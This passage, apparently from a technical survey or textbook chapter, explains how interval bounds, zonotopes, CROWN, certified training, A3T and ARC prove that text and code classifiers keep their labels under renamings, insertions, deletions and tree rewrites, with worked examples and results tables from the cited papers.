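This helps only when the first layer adds the occurrences together. A convolution combines tokens within a short window, so two uses of a variable on distant lines are first combined in a later layer, after an activation function. Recurrent networks and transformers also combine distant uses only after non-linear operations. For all these models, the analysis has to preserve the link between occurrences beyond the first layer.

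### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set in which different quantities can depend on the same unknowns. Each quantity has the form

c₀ + c₁ε₁ + … + c_mε_m,

where every ε is a number between −1 and 1 that all the quantities share. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes such a set as a sequence of affine forms with common generators, the generators being the directions in which the ε's can move a point. The interval [0.1, 0.15] becomes 0.125 + 0.025ε. If both uses of a variable have the same ε, their difference is

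(0.125 + 0.025ε) − (0.125 + 0.025ε) = 0.

With a separate ε for each use, the difference would again range from −0.05 to 0.05.

For embeddings with many coordinates, each variable needs one ε per coordinate, shared by all its occurrences. This application to renaming is again a derivation. Zhang and colleagues used intervals in their certifier for recurrent networks, but mention that it could use zonotopes instead.

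Affine layers cause no further loss, since one just applies the weights to the coefficients. ReLU is a problem only if its input z can be negative as well as positive. The textbook then encloses the bent graph of ReLU in a parallelogram. If z lies between l and u, the output is

λz + η + ηε_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and η = u(1 − λ)/2.

The term λz preserves the connection with the original names, and the new unknown absorbs the error.

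In the `memset` example, x₁ = 0.4 + 0.2ε₁ and x₂ = 0.3 + 0.2ε₂. Only z₂ can change sign. With l = −0.3 and u = 0.5, λ is 0.625 and η is about 0.094. The margin works out as roughly

0.944 + 0.075ε₁ + 0.325ε₂ − 0.094ε₃,

so it is at least 0.45. Intervals gave 0.2, and the true minimum is 0.6.

The improvement takes more memory and time, because every ReLU whose input can change sign adds an unknown that all later layers have to process. Implementations therefore cap the number of unknowns. Xie and Alanwar tested gated recurrent networks on text with different caps. With plain boxes, the bounds stopped being informative after a few dozen tokens. The more unknowns they allowed, the farther back they could certify a changed token.

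### Why boxes widen with depth

The extra width comes mostly from terms that would cancel in a calculation with single values. In the `memset` example without the ReLUs, z₁ − z₂ = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. The buffer's name cancels, so the true radius is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Layer-by-layer interval propagation bounds z₁ and z₂ separately, each with radius 0.4, and adds these radii to get 0.8 for the difference.

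In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) state this for any network made only of linear layers. If every input interval has radius ε, the smallest box around the true outputs has radius |W_L⋯W₁|ε, while IBP gives |W_L|⋯|W₁|ε. IBP's radius can be larger because it takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so terms with opposite signs can't cancel. The trouble with repeated variables has the same cause, since copying a name's embedding to several positions is itself a linear layer.

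Mao and colleagues measure tightness by the ratio of the first radius to the second, where a ratio of 1 means that IBP is exact. They prove that, for randomly initialised linear networks, this ratio falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. They also give an example of a small ReLU network in which the wrong score minus the correct one is never above −0.3, so the network is robust. IBP's upper bound on this difference is 0.6, so IBP cannot certify the network.

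Recurrent networks apply the same layer at every token, so a long function acts like a deep network. Xie and Alanwar give an example with a state of two numbers. At each token the network rotates the state, shrinks it, and adds an input that may be off by ε. The true state never moves more than about 4.7ε from zero. The interval box must stay aligned with the axes, so it grows at every rotation. Its radius after t tokens is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which is about 22,700ε after 50 tokens.

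Depth does not always have this effect. Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer, multiplies each number in its state by a nonnegative factor and does not rotate the state. Xie and Alanwar prove that the recurrence therefore adds no looseness, though the bounds on the factors and inputs at each step may already be loose.

Mirman and colleagues show that some of the loss is unavoidable. They place points on a line, two units apart, with alternating labels, and ask for a proof that the label is constant within 0.5 of each point. A network with one hidden layer can classify these regions correctly for any number of points. But with nine or more points, intervals cannot prove this for any such network. The textbook reports a more encouraging theorem, that every robust network has another close to it for which the interval proof succeeds. However, the known construction probably needs exponentially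 many units. These theorems concern numerical inputs and would apply to a code model only through its embeddings.

### Why boxes widen with the number of names

Adding a name to the list can enlarge the box but never shrink it. The studies on English keep their lists short. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* allows at most eight neighbours per word, chosen for similar meaning, and such words tend to have similar embeddings. According to the textbook, the box can be arbitrarily bad when the embeddings are arbitrary. But programmers can give a variable almost any name, and an attacker will not use only synonyms. For example, half of the attack on CodeBERT described at the start was renaming `inverse` to `CPUArchState`.

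Suppose, as a rough model, that each coordinate of each embedding is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The expected side of the box then grows slowly with the number of names, from 3.0 standard deviations for nine names to 6.5 for 1,000. The larger problem is that the corners of the box combine extreme values that usually come from different names. For a first-layer unit with random weights on 300 coordinates, the box gives an interval about √(2 × 300/π) ≈ 14 times as wide as the unit's range over the actual names.

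One can avoid that factor in the first layer by computing the unit's value for every name and then taking the minimum and maximum, as Huang and colleagues do with whole sentences and as the formula for repeated variables does. Even if the network has no linear layer that combines positions, one can build the box after the model has processed each token on its own. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* therefore inserts a trainable layer between the embeddings and the box, so that training can move the allowed words into a shape that fits a box better.

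### Linear bounds

Linear bounds enclose each number in the network between two linear functions of the input, rather than between two constants as intervals do. The best-known version is CROWN, introduced by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. For each activation function, CROWN chooses one straight line below its graph and one above it, valid over the range of inputs that function can receive. It then works back from the margin layer by layer, replacing each activation with one of its lines, until only the network's inputs are left. For a lower bound on the margin, it uses the lower line where an activation has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative.

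In the `memset` example the margin is h₁ − h₂ + 0.4. Since z₁ is always positive, h₁ equals z₁. The coefficient of h₂ is negative, so h₂ needs an upper line, and the tightest one is 0.625(z₂ + 0.3). Substituting both gives

margin ≥ 0.375x₁ + 1.625x₂ + 0.2125.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.1, where it is 0.45. This equals the zonotope's bound because the upper side of the parallelogram is the same line.

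We can again derive a way to keep renamings consistent, this time from the last step. The final bound is a linear function of the embeddings at all positions, so we can add up the coefficients for each variable and then take the minimum over its names, as for a linear first layer. Here the coefficients describe the whole network, so the effects of uses that are first combined in a later layer can cancel as well. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, do something similar for English synonyms. They use dynamic programming to evaluate the linear function over the permitted substitutions rather than over a box. Their software derives linear bounds automatically for many kinds of network, including transformers.

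CROWN is slower because it needs bounds on the input of every activation before it can draw its lines, and computing those bounds equally tightly means repeating the backward pass from each hidden layer. Zhang, Weng and colleagues report about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons, whereas two forward passes through a network of that size take a fraction of a second. Exact solvers are slower still. Reluplex can take several hours for a network with 300 neurons.

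A calculation that takes a minute may be acceptable for certifying one important function, but it is too slow to run on every example in every round of training. Gowal and colleagues therefore kept intervals, which are fast to compute but give loose bounds, and trained the network until those bounds became tight enough.

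## Training a model so that the bounds succeed

Interval bounds rarely certify a network unless it was trained for them. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, by Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, reports results on film reviews in which an attacker may replace any word with a similar one. A convolutional network trained in the ordinary way labelled 89% of the reviews correctly, but intervals certified only 0.1% of them. The network was fragile, since an attack reduced its accuracy to 7.9%. But intervals can also fail where a network is robust. Huang and colleagues allowed up to three synonym substitutions per sentence and tried every variant. Their ordinarily trained model labelled all variants correctly for 69.8% of the sentences, but the interval proof failed on most of the test set.

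Nothing in ordinary training penalises wide intervals. Take a made-up detector in which one variable's name has embedding 0.5, and the other allowed names lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Two networks compute the same margin, x − 0.2. One computes it directly. The other computes ReLU(5x) − ReLU(4x) − 0.2. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which for two labels is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), they compare as follows:

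| | Direct network | Network with 5x and 4x |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the original name | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Loss on the worst allowed name | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Interval bound on the margin | 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.6 to 1.2 |
| Upper bound on the loss | 0.60 | 1.04 |

Both networks are robust, but intervals certify only the direct one. The two networks have the same loss under ordinary training and under training on the worst variant. Only the loss in the last row makes gradient descent shrink the weights 5 and 4, which mostly cancel each other.

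### Minimising an upper bound

Adversarial training searches S(x) for a variant ẑ with a high loss and trains the model on it. Certified training computes a bound L̄ that no variant's loss can exceed, and trains the model to make L̄ small:

- ordinary training minimises the sum of L(x, y) over the training set;
- adversarial training minimises the sum of L(ẑ, y);
- certified training minimises the sum of L̄(x, y).

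For every training example,

L(ẑ, y) ≤ max over z in S(x) of L(z, y) ≤ L̄(x, y).

Huang and colleagues compute L̄ as the usual loss, with the correct label's score set to the lower end of its interval and every other label's score set to the upper end. If L̄ is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct label has the highest score even in this worst case, and the example is certified. The interval rules consist of multiplications, additions and maxima, so gradient descent can adjust the weights through them as it does through the network itself.

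Minimising L̄ alone from the start tends to fail, so both teams combine it with the ordinary loss and phase it in. Huang and colleagues lower the weight on the ordinary loss linearly from 1 to 0.25. For film reviews, Jia and colleagues raise the weight on L̄ from 0 to 0.8 while growing the boxes around the word embeddings from single points to full size. When they used full-size boxes from the start but still phased in the weight, certified accuracy on development data fell from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network and from 62.5% to 43.7% for an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. Holding the weight constant and growing only the boxes did slightly better than phasing in both. With both constant, the LSTM reached 62.0%, so its large drop came from combining full-size boxes with a changing weight.

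### Results on words and typos

Jia and colleagues compared certified training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which added four random variants of each review to the training set. Each cell gives accuracy under a genetic attack, then certified accuracy, both as percentages of 1,000 film reviews. The bag-of-words model averages the word embeddings before classifying.

| Training | Bag of words | Convolutional | LSTM |
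|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6 / 0.8 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 6.9 / 0.0 |
| Data augmentation | 34.6 / 3.5 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 33.0 / 0.0 |
| Certified | 70.5 / 68.9 | 75.0 / 74.2 | 64.7 / 63.0 |

(The abstract of *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* in the conference proceedings gives somewhat higher accuracies under attack for the baselines, 12% and 41%.) After certified training, the two figures in each cell are less than two points apart, so few failures can remain undiscovered. The trainable layer between the embeddings and the boxes was essential, since the convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy without it.

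The team also tested models that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. An attention-based model trained with data augmentation scored 70.8% under attack, close to the 73.7% it reached with certified training. But its certified accuracy was 1.4%, compared with 72.4% after certified training. The augmented model may be nearly as robust as the certifiably trained one, but this cannot be proved with intervals.

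Huang and colleagues kept their spaces small enough to enumerate. They trained shallow convolutional networks on film-review sentences and on news articles sorted by topic. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then exhaustive accuracy.

| Edits allowed | Most variants of one text | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 3 typos | 1,436,026 | 79.8 / 10.3 | 79.0 / 25.8 | 74.2 / 73.1 |
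| News, 2 typos | 260,282 | 89.5 / 65.1 | 90.5 / 81.6 | 87.6 / 87.1 |
| Reviews, 3 synonyms | 5,136 | 84.8 / 69.8 | 85.0 / 74.6 | 81.7 / 76.5 |

Certified training's advantage over adversarial training grows with the set of allowed changes, from 1.9 points for synonyms to 47.3 for three typos. In the typo test on reviews, the adversarially trained model scored 74.9% under the HotFlip attack and the certified model scored 73.1%, so anyone comparing them by attack alone would have picked the wrong model.

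Jia and colleagues report that certified training takes two to four times as long per pass over the data as ordinary training. After training, computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

### A3T: search some edits, bound the others

Boxes at fixed positions cannot describe a deletion or an insertion. Zhang and colleagues get round this with A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training), which splits a specification S into a part to search and a part to bound. For each training example x, the procedure is:

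1. Search the variants that the searched rules produce, and keep the two with the highest loss.
2. Around each of these two, build a region that contains everything the remaining rules can produce from it.
3. Push both regions through the network with intervals, and train on the larger of the two loss bounds.

The team chose by hand which rules to search and which to bound. They searched deletions, insertions, duplicated words and swaps of neighbouring characters, using either HotFlip or full enumeration, and they bounded substitutions of characters and of synonyms.

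The region in step 2 extends the stretching that Huang and colleagues used for substitutions to any rule that preserves length. Let D be the sum of the budgets of the bounded rules, and let x₁, …, x_m be all the results of a single edit, written as embeddings. The region is the convex hull (the smallest convex set) of x and the points

vᵢ = x + D(xᵢ − x).

The proof that it contains every permitted variant is short. A variant y uses k ≤ D edits. Because the edits do not overlap, each changes its own positions, and their effects add up:

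y − x = Σ (xᵢ − x) = Σ (1/D)(vᵢ − x), with both sums over the k edits used.

The k weights of 1/D add up to k/D, which is at most 1. Giving the remaining weight to x makes y a weighted average of points in the hull, so y lies in the hull.

In the `memset` example, `buf` has embedding 0.2 and `n` has embedding 0.1, so the program is the point (0.2, 0.1). Suppose the only edits are renaming `buf` to `out`, which gives (0.6, 0.1), and `n` to `size`, which gives (0.2, 0.5). With D = 2, the stretched points are (1.0, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9). Their midpoint, (0.6, 0.5), is the embedding of the program with both names changed.

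Using one factor D for all rules makes the bound looser than necessary when their effects differ. Suppose one rule has a budget of 9 and each use moves a first-layer unit by at most 0.01, while another has a budget of 1 and moves it by at most 0.1. The hull allows for a change of 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. Bounding each rule separately and adding the results gives 9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.19, which is also sound for a linear first layer.

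Zhang and colleagues tested nine specifications on small convolutional networks. Each rule could be used at most twice for news and for words in reviews, and at most once for characters in reviews. The table gives exhaustive accuracy after each kind of training, with ordinary accuracy in the last column.

| Edits allowed | Ordinary | HotFlip | A3T with HotFlip | A3T with enumeration | Ordinary accuracy, ordinary training → A3T with enumeration |
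|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: swap, substitute characters | 60.1 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 87.5 → 86.9 |
| News: delete, substitute characters | 62.5 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 86.2 | 87.5 → 87.6 |
| News: insert, substitute characters | 59.0 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 86.5 | 87.5 → 87.9 |
| Reviews: delete stop words, synonyms | 64.4 | 68.3 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 82.4 → 79.9 |
| Reviews: duplicate words, synonyms | 47.9 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 62.7 | 82.4 → 79.0 |
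| Reviews: all three word edits | 42.4 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 59.8 | 82.4 → 77.7 |
| Reviews: swap, substitute characters | 23.0 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 48.7 | 77.0 → 70.2 |
| Reviews: delete, substitute characters | 25.8 | 38.0 | 32.9 | 44.8 | 77.0 → 72.5 |
| Reviews: insert, substitute characters | 24.4 | 33.4 | 44.7 | 55.2 | 77.0 → 71.6 |

A3T with enumeration has the highest exhaustive accuracy in every row, on average 7.8 points above HotFlip training and 21.4 above ordinary training. (The paper reports averages of 6.7 and 20.3, but it miscalculates the gain from 23.0 to 48.7 as 15.7 instead of 25.7.) A3T with HotFlip is less reliable, and does worse than HotFlip training alone in the row for deleted and substituted characters in reviews.

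Swaps and substitutions both preserve length, so the team could also train on bounds for the whole specification. On news, this did as well as A3T, with 86.9% exhaustive accuracy. On reviews, it reached 47.0%, but ordinary accuracy fell to 58.8%, not far above guessing between two labels. The paper describes 47.0% as much lower than both versions of A3T, but its own table lists them at 48.7% and 35.2%. A3T's main advantage in this test was its ordinary accuracy, which was 70.2% with enumeration.

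Training budgets can matter for the edits that A3T searches. Zhang and colleagues tested models trained with budgets of 2, raising one test budget at a time from 1 to 4. When training used enumeration, exhaustive accuracy fell by 1.1 points for deleted stop words but by 11.4 points for duplicated words.

### Why the mixture certifies nothing

The loss that A3T minimises can be above or below the true worst-case loss. It may be too high because intervals are loose, or too low because the search kept only two starting points. For example, the bounds may prove that every renaming is safe when a dead statement is in either of the two places the search kept, but a renaming could still change the label when the statement is in a third place. Enumerating all the starting points does not prevent this in training, because they are still ranked before the bounded edits are added, and the worst combination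 may begin from a low-ranked one.

Computing a bound around every starting point when certifying fixes this. For `count_big` under the three rules given earlier, the dead statement and the `++` rewrites give 16 starting programs. If an interval proof over all names succeeds for each of them, the 16 proofs cover the whole specification. The number of proofs grows quickly with the budgets of the searched edits. Zhang and colleagues did not test this approach and measured robustness by enumeration instead.

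### The price in ordinary accuracy

With certified training, the ordinary accuracy of Jia and colleagues' convolutional network on film reviews fell from 89% to 81%. The network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, a lower share than the ordinary network achieved on unseen reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not fix this. One reason may be that training with interval bounds penalizes large weights that cancel, as in the example with 5x and 4x, and a network sometimes needs cancellation to express a fine distinction. Another reason is that the boxes contain points that correspond to no text, and the network is trained to label those points correctly too.

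The weight on the bound controls the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. A single pair of accuracies is therefore not enough to judge a training method, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) showed on images in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They tuned four methods automatically and compared the best trade-offs each could reach. Two recent methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, use a less strict objective. SABR bounds only a small box around a point found by an attack, and MTL-IBP averages the adversarial loss with the interval bound. Neither training loss is a sound bound, but this is harmless as long as a sound method certifies the model afterwards.

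On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, SABR reached 82.0% ordinary and 64.1% certified accuracy when each colour value could change by up to 2/255. At 8/255, SABR reached 54.9% and 35.0%, while well-tuned plain interval training reached 52.6% and 35.1%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at 8/255 has stalled. All these figures are somewhat too high because the team tuned on the test set, as is common in the field. When they tuned on separate data, all the results were worse.

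### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with intervals can give higher certified accuracy than training with zonotopes or linear bounds, although those usually certify more on a fixed network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network for handwritten digits with several kinds of bound and certified each result with the kind used to train it. Intervals gave 86.8% certified accuracy, CROWN 70.2% and zonotopes 69.8%. Across four image datasets, no tighter method consistently beat intervals.

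A strictly tighter method certifies everything a looser one does on the same weights, so its best achievable result is at least as good. The difficulty is getting gradient descent to find weights that achieve that result, and Jovanović and colleagues identify two obstacles.

CROWN's bounds can jump when a weight changes slightly. For example, a network with one weight w might output ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and interval bounds give exactly this value. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line that switches from flat to sloping when w rises past 0. Its lower bound drops from 1 to 0 at that point, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump.

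Zonotope bounds change continuously with the weights, but in a complicated way. Each uncertain ReLU contributes a ratio such as u/(u − l), and later layers multiply and add these ratios, creating many poor local optima. By contrast, the interval bounds were piecewise linear when the team changed only the first layer's weights along a line. The team also tried to repair the tighter methods, but fixing one fault often introduced another, and no repaired version outperformed intervals.

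*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) addresses the optimisation problem by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens shallow optima. In one comparison, training with ordinary gradients gave 91.2% certified accuracy with intervals and 90.0% with DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN. With smoothing, DeepPoly rose to 91.9% and intervals fell to 90.5%. This supports the explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, though smoothed DeepPoly beat the best interval result by only 0.7 points.

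Certified training still relies mainly on intervals. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) puts them at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes their popularity to ease of optimisation. The latter also cites recent work showing that networks trained with tighter bounds are more expressive. Xie and Alanwar mention a 2025 method that propagates sets such as zonotopes during training. The preference for intervals therefore depends on current optimisation methods and could change.

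### Choices for a code model

All these certified-training experiments used English text or images. For source code, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, offer a theoretical foundation for adversarial training against behaviour-preserving edits and report that their version of this training makes code models more robust to attacks. In their abstract, they do not claim to certify individual programs.

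A code model may not need a bound for renaming at all, because a preprocessor that understands scopes can replace local variables with `VAR0`, `VAR1` and so on, in order of first appearance. All consistent renamings of those variables then become the same input. English has no equivalent method. Jia and colleagues considered giving interchangeable words a single embedding, but chains of similar words put 19,122 of their 50,000 words into one class, including "good" and "bad". Placeholders discard the information in variable names, though this reduced accuracy only slightly in the test by Li and colleagues described at the start. Inserting dead code can also change the placeholders, because a new declaration near the top shifts the numbers of all later variables.

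If the names are worth keeping, renaming is the natural edit to bound because it has far too many variants to search and preserves length if every allowed name is a single token. The budget should count renamed variables rather than occurrences and should cover every local variable. The list of allowed names is harder to choose. Huang and colleagues found that they could verify up to 33.2% more examples with intervals when the embeddings placed synonyms close together, but attackers can also use names that aren't synonyms.

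Dead statements and rewrites such as `k++` to `k += 1` change the length, so they belong in the searched part. Swapping the operands of `x + y` also belongs there when the variables may be renamed, because the two edits overlap and the hull's proof no longer applies. Budgets for these edits should be small enough to allow a later proof for every combination.

The specification also affects what the model learns to rely on. Jia and colleagues deleted all words for which they had no list of substitutes, because certified training would otherwise have pushed the model to rely on those words. In code this effect is partly useful, since operators and control flow determine what a program does. But if the specification omits comments and the model can read them, training may teach it to rely on comments, which an attacker can rewrite freely, so it is safer to strip them.

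Finally, the network has to be shallow. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable interval result for BERT, which has the same kind of architecture as CodeBERT, because the bounds grew too loose with depth. A small convolutional network, or one that averages token embeddings, is a more realistic starting point, even if its ordinary accuracy is lower before certified training reduces it further.

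## Certifying insertions, deletions and tree rewrites exactly as specified

A3T searches over deletions and insertions because they shift every later token. Deleting `const` from `const int k;` moves `int` to the first position, `k` to the second, and so on to the end of the function. To cover one deletion at an unknown place, the box for each position must contain both the original token and the one after it. If neighbouring tokens always differ, the boxes for a 40-token function describe 2⁴⁰ strings, about a trillion, although deleting at most one token gives only 41 variants.

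ARC (abstract recursive certification), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021 for networks that read one token at a time, certifies robustness to insertions and deletions as well as replacements. It gives deterministic proofs for specifications written in their match-and-replace language. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* lists fixed input length as one of two main limitations of interval propagation, and wrongly includes ARC among the methods that this limits to replacements.

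### A state that does not depend on position

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) carries a state from each token to the next. The state consists of two vectors, a memory c and an output a. From the new token's embedding and the previous output, the network computes three gates f, i and o, with entries between 0 and 1, and a candidate g, with entries between −1 and 1. Then, entry by entry,

new c = f · c + i · g and new a = o · tanh(new c).

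The gate f sets how much of the old memory remains, i sets how much of the candidate is added, and o sets how much of the result reaches the output. After the last token, a small classifier computes a score for each label from the state.

The network's state has the same size after 3 tokens as after 300. Deleting a token doesn't change the later tokens, only the state the network is in when it reaches them. Variants also share the same states up to the first token where they differ, so one can compute those states once and reuse them.

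### The recurrence

Let x₁, …, x_L be the tokens of the original program, and let rule k replace s_k tokens with t_k tokens. A deletion has s = 1 and t = 0. Renaming one occurrence has s = t = 1. The dead-statement rule for `count_big` replaces a semicolon with a semicolon and eleven more tokens, so it has s = 1 and t = 12. Let E be the tally of how many times each rule has been applied so far.

The central object in ARC is H(i, j, E), the set of states the LSTM can be in after reading i tokens of a variant, when those tokens come from the first j tokens of the original through exactly the edits in E. Before any token there is only the zero state. After that, a state can arise in two ways:

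- The last token is x_j, unedited. The network was in a state from H(i − 1, j − 1, E) and has just read x_j.
- Rule k has just replaced the last s_k tokens of the original. The network was in a state from H(i − t_k, j − s_k, E − k), where E − k has one use of rule k fewer, and has just read the replacement.

In symbols, H(i, j, E) is the union of

{LSTM(x_j, h) : h in H(i − 1, j − 1, E)}

and, for every rule k that matches the last s_k tokens,

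{LSTM(z, h) : z in f_k(x_{j−s_k+1} … x_j), h in H(i − t_k, j − s_k, E − k)}.

For a deletion, z is empty and the state stays the same. Zhang and colleagues prove by induction that the union of H(i, L, E) over all lengths i and all tallies within the budgets is exactly the set of final states of the variants in S(x).

These sets still grow exponentially, because each beginning contributes its own state. ARC therefore replaces each set with one box. It puts the embeddings of all permitted replacements into a box, runs the LSTM step in interval arithmetic, and replaces each union with a join, the smallest interval that contains both parts. Joining [1, 2] and [10, 12] gives [1, 12], which includes 5 although neither part does. All three changes can only enlarge a set, so the final box contains every true final state, and the method is sound.

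### Four tokens by hand

Take the declaration `register const int k` as the whole input. One rule deletes `register` or `const`, and another renames `k` to `n` or `m`. Each has a budget of 1, which gives nine variants. Let the embeddings be 0.8 for `register`, 0.2 for `const`, 0.4 for `int`, 0.1 for `k`, 0.3 for `n` and 0.5 for `m`. To keep the arithmetic short, replace the LSTM with a network whose state is a single number:

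new h = h/2 + embedding.

| Last original token covered | No edit | One deletion | One renaming | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | – | – |
| `register` | 0.8 | 0 | – | – |
| `const` | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 | – | – |
| `int` | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.8 | – | – |
| `k` | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.5 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.55 to 0.9 |

The third row contains the first join. If the deletion removed `register`, the network reads `const` from state 0 and reaches 0.2. If it removed `const`, the network stays at 0.8. ARC joins the two results into [0.2, 0.8] and reads `int` once for both. To compute the "both" entry in the last row, ARC halves the interval above it, [0.5, 0.8], to get [0.25, 0.4], then adds the box [0.3, 0.5] for the two new names.

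The four final entries join to [0.35, 0.9]. If the model classifies every state above 0.3 as "vulnerable", all nine variants are certified. Certification takes nine interval steps, while running the variants separately takes 30 ordinary steps. Two real variants, `const int k` and `register int m`, reach the ends of the final interval, but only because the state is one number that rises with each input.

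### What it costs

The rules have fixed lengths, so j and E determine i, and ARC needs at most one box for each pair of j and E. Zhang and colleagues give the number of LSTM steps as

O(L · n · δ₁ ⋯ δ_n)

for n rules with budgets δ₁ to δ_n. The number of tallies is exactly (δ₁ + 1) ⋯ (δ_n + 1), since a rule may also go unused.

The function `count_big` has 47 tokens, and its three rules have budgets of 9, 1 and 2, so there are 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 tallies. Counting every token of every replacement, ARC would need at most 4,546 interval steps to cover all 161,243,136 strings. Because the rename budget equals the number of occurrences, ARC doesn't need to count renamings. It can instead put the old name and the five new ones into a box at each occurrence, which leaves 6 tallies and at most 406 steps. However, ARC then merges renamed and original beginnings early, which may loosen the bounds.

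The rules also do not have to be regular expressions. Every match refers to the original program, so a parser or data-flow analysis can mark in advance where each rule applies, and the recurrence only looks up the marks.

### Trees

A Tree-LSTM computes a state for each leaf of a tree and then works upwards, combining the states of two children into one for their parent. Zhang and colleagues adapt the recurrence by keeping, for each node and tally, a box for everything that the edited subtree can produce. At a parent, the edits in E may have happened in either child, so the certifier tries every way to share them out:

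H(parent, E) = union over E′ within E of {combine(h, g) : h in H(left, E′), g in H(right, E − E′)}.

Dividing the edits at each node raises the complexity to O(size · (δ₁ ⋯ δ_n)²). For example, with two rules that each have a budget of 2, each node has 9 possible tallies and 36 ways to split them.

Each edit becomes a small operation on a tree. Substituting a synonym changes the word in a leaf. Duplicating a word turns its leaf into a node with two identical leaves. Deleting a leaf moves its sibling up into the parent's place. Deletion needs one more case because, with a budget of 2, deletions can remove a whole subtree made of two stop words.

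This is the published form of ARC closest to the syntax trees of programs, though the paper's trees are binary parses of English sentences, with words only at the leaves. A block of code can have any number of statements, so one would first have to convert its tree to binary form. Trees would then make it possible to flip a comparison and rename a variable inside it at the same time, which the string language does not allow. To turn `a[i] > 9` into `9 < a[i]`, a certifier could combine the same child states in the opposite order with the other operator, keeping any edits those states already include, such as a renaming of `i`.

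### Results on film reviews

Zhang and colleagues tested ARC only on English film reviews. The LSTM and the Bi-LSTM, which also reads the sentence backwards, label SST2 sentences as positive or negative. The Tree-LSTM chooses among five labels for parsed SST sentences, which explains its lower accuracy. Each rule has a budget of 2. The three middle columns give certified accuracy, then exhaustive accuracy.

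| Model and edits | Ordinary training | HotFlip training | ARC training | Ordinary accuracy, ordinary training → ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM: delete stop words, synonyms | 4.6 / 68.9 | 4.3 / 74.6 | 72.5 / 77.0 | 84.6 → 82.5 |
| LSTM: duplicate words, synonyms | 0.5 / 55.1 | 0.0 / 62.0 | 55.4 / 64.0 | 84.6 → 80.2 |
| LSTM: delete, duplicate | 1.2 / 65.2 | 0.0 / 68.7 | 69.4 / 74.6 | 84.6 → 82.6 |
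| Tree-LSTM: delete stop words, synonyms | 4.1 / 33.8 | 1.6 / 38.4 | 30.9 / 41.9 | 50.3 → 46.4 |
| Tree-LSTM: duplicate words, synonyms | 0.0 / 17.9 | 0.0 / 29.0 | 17.1 / 37.6 | 50.3 → 46.1 |
| Tree-LSTM: delete, duplicate | 0.0 / 25.7 | 0.0 / 32.1 | 19.2 / 40.0 | 50.3 → 46.5 |
| Bi-LSTM: delete stop words, synonyms | 8.2 / 68.0 | 9.2 / 73.4 | 70.9 / 77.5 | 83.0 → 83.5 |
| Bi-LSTM: duplicate words, synonyms | 2.1 / 56.1 | 0.1 / 55.5 | 59.8 / 66.4 | 83.0 → 80.2 |
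| Bi-LSTM: delete, duplicate | 6.4 / 65.5 | 0.0 / 55.7 | 66.2 / 71.8 | 83.0 → 82.6 |

The ordinarily trained LSTM in the first row is right on all variants of 68.9% of the sentences, but ARC certifies only 4.6%. After training on ARC's bounds, certified accuracy for the LSTM and Bi-LSTM comes within 4.5 to 8.6 points of exhaustive accuracy. The certificates are weakest for the Tree-LSTM, the version best suited to syntax trees, where the gap is 11 to 21 points. The team gave the bound a weight of 0.5 to 1.0 when training the sequence models but at most 0.10 for the trees, which may explain part of the difference.

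Another experiment used rules that replace or delete whole phrases, which makes them closer to the idioms of a programming language. The rules replace "this is" with "it's" or "the movie" with "this film", delete "one of" from "one of the most", and double an exclamation mark. Each rule could be applied at most once, along with up to two synonym substitutions. For an LSTM trained with ARC, ARC certified 74.2% of the sentences, and exhaustive accuracy was 77.1%.

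To see how the certificates stand up to larger budgets, the team took the LSTM trained for two duplications and two synonyms and raised both budgets together:

| Budget for each rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under HotFlip | 71.2 | 70.0 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Exhaustive accuracy | 67.3 | 64.0 | 61.9 | not computed | not computed |
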